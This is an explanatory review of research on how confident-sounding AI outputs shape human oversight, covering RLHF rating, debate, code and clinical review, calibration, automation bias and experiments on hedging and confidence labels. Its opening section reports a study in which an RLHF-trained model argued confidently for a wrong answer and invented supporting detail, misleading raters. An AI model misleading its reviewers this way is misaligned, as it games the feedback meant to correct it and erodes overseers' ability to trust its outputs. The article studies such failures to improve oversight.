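# How Confident AI Outputs Affect Human Oversight

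## Who reviews AI outputs, and how an output signals confidence

Human oversight of artificial intelligence usually means that a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it or uses it to train another model. The reviewer may be a rater labelling training data, a judge of a debate between AI systems, a programmer reading AI-written code or a clinician weighing AI advice about a patient. Reviewers seldom have the time or knowledge to redo the task themselves, so they rely partly on cues such as how confident the output sounds. Researchers in several fields have studied whether people accept an output more readily because it sounds confident, even when it is wrong.

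Human reviewers can accept a wrong answer that is argued confidently. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired raters to judge a language model's answers to reading-comprehension questions, with three minutes for each. One question depended on whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story were robots or an alien race. They were robots, but the model chose the alien race. After its stock opening, "I think Answer B is right", it argued without hedging that the text "clearly establishes the Belphins as an alien race" and that their origin was "clearly not Earth-based". It copied passages from the story that seemed to prove both points. The rater concluded that the argument "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

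The raters had reason to be careful, because Wen and colleagues paid them $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and during rater training had dropped candidates who agreed blindly with the model. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), too long to read at normal speed in the three minutes the raters had. The three to five people who had settled the correct answer to each question had no time limit. The model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny and old by 2026 standards, so the case illustrates the reviewer's position but doesn't show how often current models make such mistakes.

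### Four settings for review

The Belphin rater was doing a version of the work used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model until the reward model scores its outputs well. The reviewer sees a prompt with either one answer to rate or two to choose between. On Chatbot Arena, a public website whose votes Wen and colleagues used to train one of their reward models, users type a prompt, look at answers from two models and pick the better one. The reward model learns only from that pick, which doesn't show whether the voter checked a fact or liked the tone.

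Commercial raters can work under pressure similar to that on the people in the experiment. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, described contract workers who rated answers for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, with deadlines as short as three minutes. The answers covered subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws, in which the workers had no special expertise. Under Google's guidelines, they were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", but did not need to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness. The workers did not know where their feedback went. Google replied that the ratings did not directly change its models' output, that it had other ways of promoting accuracy, and that some of the workers may have been training the system for tone and presentation. A rater scoring presentation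 can fairly give a confident answer a higher mark, which becomes a problem only if someone later treats that mark as evidence that the answer is correct.

Some raters also get AI help with the rating. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and label each one accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of attribution. An AI assistant could show them web search results, selected quotations, its reasoning, its verdict and a confidence score, and the researchers varied which of these appeared. These raters see two AI outputs at once, the sentence and the assistant's opinion of it, and each signals confidence in its own way.

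Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two instances of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge, who usually lacks the expertise to answer it alone, decides between them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias* that the method depends on truthful arguments having a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single AI argue for a single answer. In the standard version, they assign the answer so that the AI argues for the correct one half the time. In "open" consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers. In both debate and consultancy, the judge gives a decision, sometimes as a probability, which developers can use to evaluate the AI or reward it in training.

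An AI's confident tone affects the judge differently in debate and consultancy. Two debaters can sound equally certain, and then the judge has little reason to favor either based on tone. A consultant has no opponent whose confidence could offset its own. Recchia and colleagues add that judges may know or guess which answer the AI would give if asked directly, and may assume that a system worth evaluating is competent. Judges with those beliefs lean toward that answer before reading the arguments.

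In code review, the reviewer can at least run the output. Wen and colleagues gave students with Python experience a problem description and ten minutes to judge whether an AI-written program was correct. The students could write their own test cases and run the program on them. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark that supplied the problems has about 34 for each. A wrong program can pass all the reviewer's tests and still fail on inputs the reviewer didn't think of. Outside the laboratory, approved code becomes part of a product, and other programmers build on it. When an AI agent wrote the code, the reviewer often also reads the agent's own account of its changes.

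Clinicians have long interpreted the values supplied by instruments such as laboratory analyzers. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, clinical decision support supplies the interpretation itself, such as a suggested diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Prescribing software is a common example. For an experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated system that showed an alert when the prescriber entered a medicine the software had flagged. The alert gave a general warning, then the details, and offered direct access to a standard drug reference. The prescriber could remove the medicine or override the alert with a reason. Apart from a few autonomous systems, such as one that screens for diabetic eye disease, clinical decision support leaves the final decision about a patient's treatment to the clinician.

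### How an output signals confidence

A confidence cue is anything in an output that signals certainty. The most visible cue is stated confidence, a number or level such as "95%" or "high". Developers can obtain this number in different ways. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on the same sentence, discarded the runs whose output failed a format check, took the most common rating as the verdict, and reported the share of the remaining runs that agreed with it. If all 50 runs passed the check and 40 of them returned "accurate", the score would be 80%. This score measures the model's consistency, which is informative only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be right. A chatbot that writes "I am 95% sure" instead generates the number as part of its text. A clinical risk estimate is harder to interpret because "70% risk" describes the patient, but a hurried reader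 may take it as a measure of how sure the system is.

Words also signal confidence, but less precisely than numbers do. "I'm certain" and "clearly" make a claim sound more certain, while "it may be" and "probably" make it sound less certain. These phrases have no fixed value, so one reviewer can read "probably" as 55% and another can read it as 85%. They make up much of what researchers call assertiveness, which is how certain the wording sounds, regardless of how reliable the model is.

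The confidence cue that is easiest to overlook is a plain assertion with no explicit marker. "The Belphins are an alien race" contains neither a number nor an adverb to signal confidence, but it still presents the matter as settled. When a person makes such a statement, it is reasonable to infer that they are confident, because people commonly mention their doubts. A language model can produce the same sentence whether or not it is reliable on the point. Supporting detail makes an output seem even more certain. In another of the arguments that Wen and colleagues collected, the model invented economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the reviewer's comment began "Agree!".

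Code is especially likely to look certain whether or not it is correct. A programmer can hedge in a comment, but the code itself can't express uncertainty, so a mistaken algorithm and a sound one can both appear as complete, tidy functions that run without error messages. Alerting software can also imply certainty by not raising an alert. When a prescriber has seen alerts for earlier errors, the absence of one suggests that the medicine is safe.

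Fluent wording may in itself make people less critical. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, an article from October 2026, proposes that clinicians put less effort into forming an alternative interpretation when a recommendation is coherent, and so become more likely to accept it uncritically. Sánchez finds it plausible that assured language conveys more confidence than the output warrants, but adds that none of the studies in the review tested the idea directly.

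Removing a confidence number from an answer leaves the other confidence cues in place. If an answer read "The Belphins are clearly an alien race (confidence: 95%)", cutting the percentage would leave "clearly", and cutting "clearly" would leave an equally flat assertion. The actual Belphin answer never had a number. To remove the assertion, a designer has to withhold the verdict, and even then the AI may have chosen which passages the reviewer reads. An experiment that shows people the same answer with and without a percentage therefore measures only the effect of the percentage. If it finds no effect, reviewers may still be responding to the wording.

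### Calibration, reliance and automation bias

None of this would be a problem if AI systems sounded sure only when they were right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. This describes a large set of answers and does not guarantee that any particular one is right. Even a perfectly calibrated system gets one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong, and the number does not help a reviewer find the wrong one. Flat assertions are harder to assess because they include no confidence figure to compare with the system's past accuracy.

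Deference means accepting the AI's answer in place of one's own judgment or check. It is not an error in itself, and a reviewer who defers to a system that is nearly always right will nearly always be right too. Over-reliance is deference that leads to errors the reviewer would not have made alone. People get hard cases wrong without any help, so a radiologist who misses a tumor that the AI also missed has not necessarily over-relied on it if she would have missed the tumor unaided. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right. The same reviewer can over-rely on the AI in some cases and under-rely on it in others.

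Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe users who grow less vigilant and give a system more responsibility than it was designed to handle. The idea developed in aviation in the 1990s, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, studied pilots in computerized cockpits who relied on automated cues instead of actively seeking information. Medicine also had early decision aids, including software for reading electrocardiograms, which *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* dates to the 1950s. Lyell and colleagues cite later studies that found automation bias in the computer-aided reading of electrocardiograms and mammograms.

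*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two errors that the bias can produce. A person makes a commission error by following a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary information. A person makes an omission error by failing to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. The Belphin rater's mistake resembles a commission error. A prescriber who takes the absence of an alert as a sign of safety, and so overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, has made an omission error.

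Automation bias has causes other than confident-sounding outputs. People may follow a machine because it has been right before, because they are tired, or because checking takes too long, and they might do so even when its advice is tentative. The narrower question about confidence is whether a confidence cue raises the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept, and whether that makes their review worse than it would be without the cue.

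Answering yes to the first part does not settle the second. An informative cue can lead reviewers to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the gain may outweigh the loss, depending on how often the AI is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is. The relevant comparison is with similar reviewers who judge the same output under the same conditions without the cue. For the Belphin answer, that would mean another rater with the same passage and the same three minutes, who reads an argument without the word "clearly" or sees the quotations without a verdict.

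## How to tell harmful deference from sensible reliance

A reviewer can be right to trust confident answers more than hesitant ones. If the AI's confidence is calibrated, its 95% answers are right more often than its 60% answers, and a reviewer with limited time should spend it on the 60% ones. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) restates an established result that when a decision depends only on the AI's confidence, and that confidence is calibrated, the best policy is to accept every answer above some threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance would do.

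### What calibrated confidence is worth

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs. It rates 600 of them as 95% likely to be right, and 30 of those are wrong. It rates the other 400 as 60% likely to be right, and 160 of those are wrong. The ratings are perfectly calibrated. A reviewer accepts every output rated 95% without looking and checks every output rated 60%. If the checks catch every error, 30 of the 190 wrong outputs get through.

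Now the same AI marks all 1,000 outputs as 95% confident. The outputs are no worse than before and the reviewer follows the same rule, but the rule no longer calls for any checks, so all 190 errors get through. A reviewer with no marks but time for 400 checks would do better by picking outputs at random, catching 76 errors on average and missing 114.

| Marks the reviewer sees | Outputs checked | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
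|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 600, 60% on 400 | 400 | 30 of 190 | 16% |
| None | 400 at random | 114 of 190 | 60% |
| 95% on all 1,000 | 0 | 190 of 190 | 100% |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows behave identically, but their results differ because the AI's marks track accuracy in only one case. An observer therefore can't tell sensible reliance from harmful deference just by watching how readily someone accepts a confident answer.

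An overconfident AI's confidence scores can still help reviewers decide which answers to trust. In one condition of the online experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), the researchers shifted the AI's scores upward for right and wrong answers alike. The best threshold for trusting the AI moved from 50% to 75%, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before. A reviewer who knew about the shift could raise the threshold and use the scores just as effectively. But reviewers may not realize that an AI is overconfident. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only about 26% of the participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. And if an AI gives every answer a score of 95%, even a reviewer who knows about the problem can't use the scores to tell which answers are more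 likely to be right.

### A definition of the harm

The harmful effect of confidence is the rise in the probability that a reviewer accepts a wrong output when that output carries a stronger confidence cue. If reviewers accept a wrong answer 30% of the time when it is hedged and 45% of the time when the same answer is assertive, the effect is 15 percentage points.

Even the reviewer with perfectly calibrated marks shows this effect, accepting every wrong output marked 95% and none marked 60%. The rise is therefore a drawback of relying on confidence, though the benefits can outweigh it. Judging whether they do also requires P(accept | right, c), the probability of accepting a right output with the same cue. Suppose a more assertive style raises acceptance by 20 points for right and wrong outputs alike. Across the 1,000 outputs, reviewers accept 162 more right ones and 38 more wrong ones.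 The change is worthwhile if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but not if accepting a wrong output is more than about 4.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The assertive style does not help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones here. It makes them accept more of both, and most of the extra outputs they accept are right only because the AI is usually right.

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge reliance by how a case turned out. Many call reliance appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can know whether it was appropriate until the result is in. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI was "appropriate" once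 and "inappropriate" once, although the two cases looked the same to the person deciding. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it can be expected to do better than the person would. By that standard, accepting the 600 outputs marked 95% is sensible for anyone who would get fewer than 95% of them right unaided, and the 30 errors are bad luck. This is a fair argument against blaming individual reviewers. But outcomes still matter for oversight, because someone has to count the errors that get through, whether or not the reviewer was reasonable to miss them.

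### Weighing the AI's confidence against one's own

The reviewer in the first example had no opinion until a check settled the matter. Usually a reviewer has a partial opinion, and it may conflict with the AI's. Odds make it easy to combine the two. Say the reviewer thinks an answer is 70% likely to be wrong, which puts the odds that it is right at 3 to 7. The AI marks the answer 95%, which means odds of 19 to 1 if the mark is calibrated. Assume also that right and wrong were equally likely before anyone looked, and that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the AI's. The combined odds are then the product:

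(3/7) × (19/1) = 57/7, or about 8.1 to 1

The answer is about 89% likely to be right, so the reviewer should accept it despite her doubts. But suppose that answers with this mark are in fact right only 60% of the time. The AI's evidence is then worth odds of only 3 to 2:

(3/7) × (3/2) = 9/14, or about 0.64 to 1

Now the answer is only about 39% likely to be right, and she should reject it. She sees the same screen in both cases, so she can tell whether giving up her own view is correct or a mistake only from the AI's track record.

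The calculation assumes that wrongly accepting an output is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, and that an output is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone assesses it. If a wrong acceptance does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the reviewer needs odds better than 10 to 1, and 8.1 to 1 is not enough. The even prior matters because 81% of the 1,000 outputs in the batch are right, which is odds of about 4.3 to 1. If the reviewer and the AI have each already taken that into account, multiplying their odds counts it twice, and the product has to be divided by 4.3. The two results then fall to about 66% and 13%. She would still accept in the first case and reject in the second, but with much less confidence when she accepts.

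Independence is harder to guarantee. Suppose the reviewer doubts 60 of the 600 outputs marked 95%, and all 30 errors are among those 60. The mark is still calibrated across all 600, because calibration is an average, but only half of the outputs she doubts are right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which this kind of problem prevents a reviewer from making the best decisions if she always trusts an answer more when either her own confidence or the AI's is higher. This is true even when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and hers rises with accuracy.

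*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) used a card game with 703 people to test whether an AI's confidence is more useful when it fits with people's own. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile, then saw the AI's calibrated percentage and could change the guess. By controlling which cards players saw, the researchers created three groups that differed in how well players' confidence fit with the AI's, though the AI was equally well calibrated in all three. When players' first guesses were poor, the two groups with a better fit ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the group with the worst fit.

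A reviewer's estimate that they are "70%" sure can also be wrong. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that people made more reliance errors when their own confidence didn't match their correctness, regardless of whether the AI's confidence matched its correctness. Calibrating the AI better therefore can't fix every error of deference.

### Measures of deference

The simplest measure is the false acceptance rate, which is 30 out of 190 for the reviewer with calibrated marks. It shows how many errors get past a reviewer, but not how many would have got past the same person working alone.

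People would misjudge some items even without the AI. To account for this, researchers can give the same items to unassisted reviewers and compare the two groups' error rates on the items the AI gets wrong. If unassisted reviewers misjudge 25% of those items and assisted reviewers misjudge 40%, the loss in accuracy is 15 percentage points. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance this way in their fact-checking study. The measure applies only to groups, because nobody can see what an assisted reviewer would have decided alone.

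To study individual decisions, researchers ask each person for an answer, show the AI's advice, and ask again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, derived a pair of measures from this procedure:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the right answer.
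- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person kept the right answer.

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Both measures exclude cases in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those cases. The exclusion is reasonable, but a confident AI that endorses a reviewer's mistake may stop the reviewer from looking further, and neither measure would detect this.

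Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%. There were only two possible answers, so a person who didn't keep a right answer must have switched to the AI's wrong one, and this happened in about 28% of cases. Participants therefore followed an AI that contradicted them almost equally often when it was right (30%) and when it was wrong (28%). This suggests that they were reluctant to change their answers more than they were able to recognize wrong advice, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign of that ability. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the rates were 39% and 31%, so participants distinguished right advice from wrong somewhat better.

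*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that, across ten datasets in medicine, misinformation and other fields, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in most of these disagreements, people lost far more correct answers by refusing good advice than by following bad advice. The paper separates two quantities that a single reliance score combines: how willing people are to follow the AI at all, and how well they distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. An informative confidence cue should help people distinguish the two, while an uninformative cue can only change how willing they are to follow the AI.

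*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar separation in terms of payoffs. It calculates the best scores that two ideal decision-makers could reach by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's in each case. The first can choose freely, while the second must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The difference between their scores is the loss from following the AI too much or too little overall. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. When Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment with questions from the US law school admission test, they found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI in the wrong cases, so simply telling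 people to trust the AI less would have helped little.

Papers use "over-reliance" to mean different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies. Ten graded people only on whether they accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, and another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. If a person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong, the first method counts the case as over-reliance and Schemmer's leaves it out. Over-reliance figures from two studies are comparable only if the researchers counted the same cases.

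### What a study must do to isolate confidence

To measure the effect of confidence, researchers have to show the same output with different confidence cues and randomly assign people to the versions. Comparing confident wrong answers with different, hesitant ones isn't enough, because the confident answers may also be more plausible or better argued. Any changes to the wording must not add reasons or evidence.

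A study needs to include both right and wrong AI outputs and report the results for each separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why, although it tested explanations rather than confidence. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations made people follow the AI more, and this increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The overall rate alone would have made people seem better at judging the advice.

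Studies need a group that sees the AI's answer without the confidence cue. An unassisted group is a useful addition but can't replace it, because comparing assisted with unassisted people measures the effect of everything the AI provides, including its verdict and arguments. Researchers should also report how well the cue tracked accuracy in the experiment and what participants could learn about it. If the instructions describe the AI's confidence as reliable when the researchers have secretly inflated it, participants who trust it are acting sensibly on what they know. Their errors show how much damage a misleading cue can do, but they aren't evidence of gullibility.

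The proportion of wrong outputs matters for a similar reason. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right 86% of the time on hotel reviews, but to get enough errors to study, they selected the reviews participants saw so that it was wrong on half of them. The participants' overall accuracy therefore can't show whether the AI would be a net help in ordinary use, and people who see that many errors may become warier than they otherwise would.

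Many relevant studies vary something other than confidence. Some vary only whether the advice is correct. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) did this with 223 dermatologists, who had a RAIR of about 10% and an RSR of about 86%. Such a study can show how often people follow wrong advice and how much harm it does. It can't show that confidence is responsible, because people might have followed the same advice if it had been presented tentatively. Other studies give everyone identical advice but tell some people that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. These studies show whether people treat AI advisers differently from human ones. People may do so partly because they assume that machines are sure of their answers, but varying only the label can't separate that assumption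 from a belief that machines are accurate or objective.

Observational studies have the opposite weakness, because other factors vary along with the AI's confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners and saw each partner's answer, confidence score and explanation. When teams based their final answer on the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time, which suggests that the scores were a poor guide to choosing between conflicting answers. But as Gor and colleagues acknowledge, the more confident AI partners may also have given better explanations or faced easier questions, so the recordings can't show how the teams would have treated the same answers with different scores.

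## Experiments that vary how confident the AI seems

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, came close to isolating the effect of an AI's confidence. In their experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up wherever they liked. Of these, 114 worked without AI. The other 290 saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

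### Hedges and flat answers

For one group, every answer opened with a flat "Yes" or "No". For two other groups, an expression of doubt replaced that opening on a randomly chosen half of the questions. One of these groups saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

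| Group | Opening of the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | (none) | 35.3% | 77.9% |
| Never hedged | Flat | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person hedges | Flat | 56.4% | 92.2% |
| First-person hedges | Hedged | 48.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | Flat | 67.2% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | Hedged | 52.0% | 83.1% |

For the people without AI, the last two columns show how often they reached the AI's answer on their own. In the group with first-person hedges, a flat opening raised the false acceptance rate by about 8 percentage points and acceptance of right answers by 3. In the group with impersonal hedges, the increases were about 15 and 12 points. Kim and colleagues split the results by right and wrong answers only as an exploratory analysis, so these figures are less reliable than their planned comparison of overall accuracy. In that comparison,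 the group with first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for the group that never saw a hedge.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. Someone who only trusted hedged answers less would have rejected as many right ones as wrong ones. Participants did somewhat better, probably because a hedge also prompted some of them to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, they spent 2.23 minutes on a hedged answer and 1.84 on an unhedged one. An uninformative cue can therefore help a reviewer who is able to check an answer but otherwise would not.

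The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong, which in this experiment was half the time. If people accepted answers from a more accurate AI at the same rates, random first-person hedges would lead them to reject more right answers than wrong ones once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%.

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" may also have made people warier of answers that had no hedge. People who saw them accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. The difference seems to have arisen because first-person hedges lowered people's opinion of the whole system. Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often mentioned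 conflicting sources or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future.

Much of the over-reliance remained even when the answer was hedged. People accepted 48% of the wrong answers that had a first-person hedge, while only 35% of people without AI made the same mistakes. Having any AI answer reduced searching far more than a confident opening did. People without AI searched the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw only unhedged answers.

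### Confidence labels and longer explanations

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used a label to show the AI's confidence and kept the wording of its advice the same. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working unaided in a pilot got about 26% right.

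On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched whether the AI's advice was right, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, the label was misleading, showing high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the remaining five, the AI was moderately confident. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers on the puzzles with matching labels, and by 2 points on those with misleading labels.

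Fregosi and colleagues measured how people who were right at first responded to wrong advice. The ratio of ending up wrong to staying right was 0.46 when the AI was highly confident and 0.14 when it was only slightly confident. Most people kept their right answer either way, but a confident label made them more likely to give it up. The effect on right advice was larger. Among people who were wrong at first, the ratio of staying wrong to ending up right was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence, so a low-confidence label led people to ignore a great deal of good advice.

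The design weakens these results because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so no puzzle appeared with both a high and a low label. Some wrong suggestions may have been more tempting than others regardless of the label. The results for moderate confidence are weak evidence of this. With wrong advice, the ratio was 0.07, lower than for slight confidence, although it should have fallen between the other two if confidence were the only influence. The gap is small enough to be chance, but Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that puzzle difficulty could have affected their results.

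They also suggest that people may have sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when the label matched (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the results could also occur without people sensing this, because someone who always gives more weight to a high label and less to a low one will gain accuracy where labels match and gain little where they mislead. The ratings varied much more with confidence than with calibration: 2.48 for highly confident advice and 1.87 for slightly confident advice.

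*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) again varied the AI's wording, and also varied the length of its explanations. It showed 301 people answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Of these, 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations, and the other 179 saw explanations rewritten to express low, medium or high confidence at three different lengths. Nobody saw the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer.

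When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the models were right. Their estimates varied with the wording, and longer explanations raised them even when the answers were no more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The random hedges in the medical experiment could help only by prompting people to check, but wording that follows the model's internal confidence gives them information about the answer itself. However, the experiment measured people's belief in the answers, which doesn't translate directly into accepting them. A person whose estimate rises from 60% to 80% might have accepted the answer at either level.

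### When people resist a confident AI

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) appears to show the opposite effect in lie detection. Its 373 participants each read ten short accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline, and judged whether the writer was lying. They saw the score of a fictitious AI lie detector on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and gave their own judgment on an identical slider. One group worked with a detector that was right 54% of the time, and the other with one that was right 89% of the time.

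People's ratings generally ended up further from the accurate detector's score as its confidence rose, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. When the detector called a statement a lie, people rated it on average 19 points closer to the truthful end than the detector had, but when it called a statement true, they moved only 5 points the other way. People's ratings differed even more from the less accurate detector's scores, in both directions.

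Loconte and colleagues describe this as people rejecting confident judgments, but the distance between two sliders is an awkward measure of rejection. Someone might privately put a statement at +20 and always move halfway towards the detector's score. If the detector shows −10, she ends at +5, 15 points away from it. If it shows −40, she ends at −10, 30 points away. The more confident accusation doubles the distance but also changes her verdict from true to false. People could therefore accept confident accusations more often and still produce the pattern the researchers found. The share of people who ended up on the detector's side at each level of confidence would be a better measure.

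The difference between accusations and other judgments is harder to dismiss. When Loconte and colleagues looked only at the size of the disagreement between people and the detector, ignoring its direction, it grew with the detector's confidence for accusations but did not change significantly for statements the detector called true. This is consistent with people starting out believing the writer, because an accusation is then further from their own view. Resisting the detector also made people less accurate than they would have been if they had adopted its scores. On a measure of how well ratings separated true statements from lies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.90 alone, but the people who saw its scores reached only 0.76.

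The researchers offer two explanations. One is that people overestimate their ability to spot lies, which is close to chance. Participants who thought they had outperformed the detector tended to disagree with it more, though the correlation was modest (0.34). The other comes from truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. A score alone, even a confident one, may not overcome that assumption, especially because a false accusation does social harm.

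These explanations don't apply equally to other kinds of review. The reluctance to accuse could matter when an AI flags fraud, a plagiarized essay or a dishonest insurance claim. It should matter little when people check whether a program handles empty inputs or whether a sentence about a river is accurate. Overrating one's own ability could matter in any review, but it should matter less when people know they lack the answer, as most participants in the medical and puzzle experiments probably knew. The lie-detection task also offered no reward for being right. Loconte and colleagues suspect that people would resist even more if they knew what would happen to an accused writer.

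The detailed pattern also depends partly on which participants are included. The researchers left out 120 people, nearly all of whom had failed attention checks. When they put them back in, the interaction effect of the detector's accuracy, confidence and verdict on disagreement was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that people resist accusations by an AI, but weaker evidence that confidence itself puts them off.

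### Less effort, but too little weight on the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 1,501 paid participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability that it was true, produced with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could search for evidence. Here, too, people overrated their own judgment, and they responded to the AI's confidence in two ways that seem incompatible.

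When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, people were right 62% of the time, so their own evidence was useful. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI, so in that sense they responded too little to it. But they also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave a probability of 50%.

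A confident AI can lead a reviewer to search less, and she can still give too much weight to what she finds, because she gathers evidence before weighing it against the AI's. In a simple version of their model, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence about 0.8 times its proper weight and their own about 1.6 times, where the weights are exponents on the odds.

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the reviewer's own quick search points the other way with odds of 4 to 1. If true and false were equally likely beforehand and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct combination is:

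9/4 = 2.25 to 1

The statement is about 69% likely to be true. With the estimated weights, the reviewer instead arrives at:

9^0.8 / 4^1.6 ≈ 5.8/9.2 ≈ 0.63 to 1

She thinks it is only 39% likely to be true and rejects it. She may have searched for less time because the AI seemed confident, but she still overruled it on evidence that was too weak. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's evidence would raise it by only 0.1.

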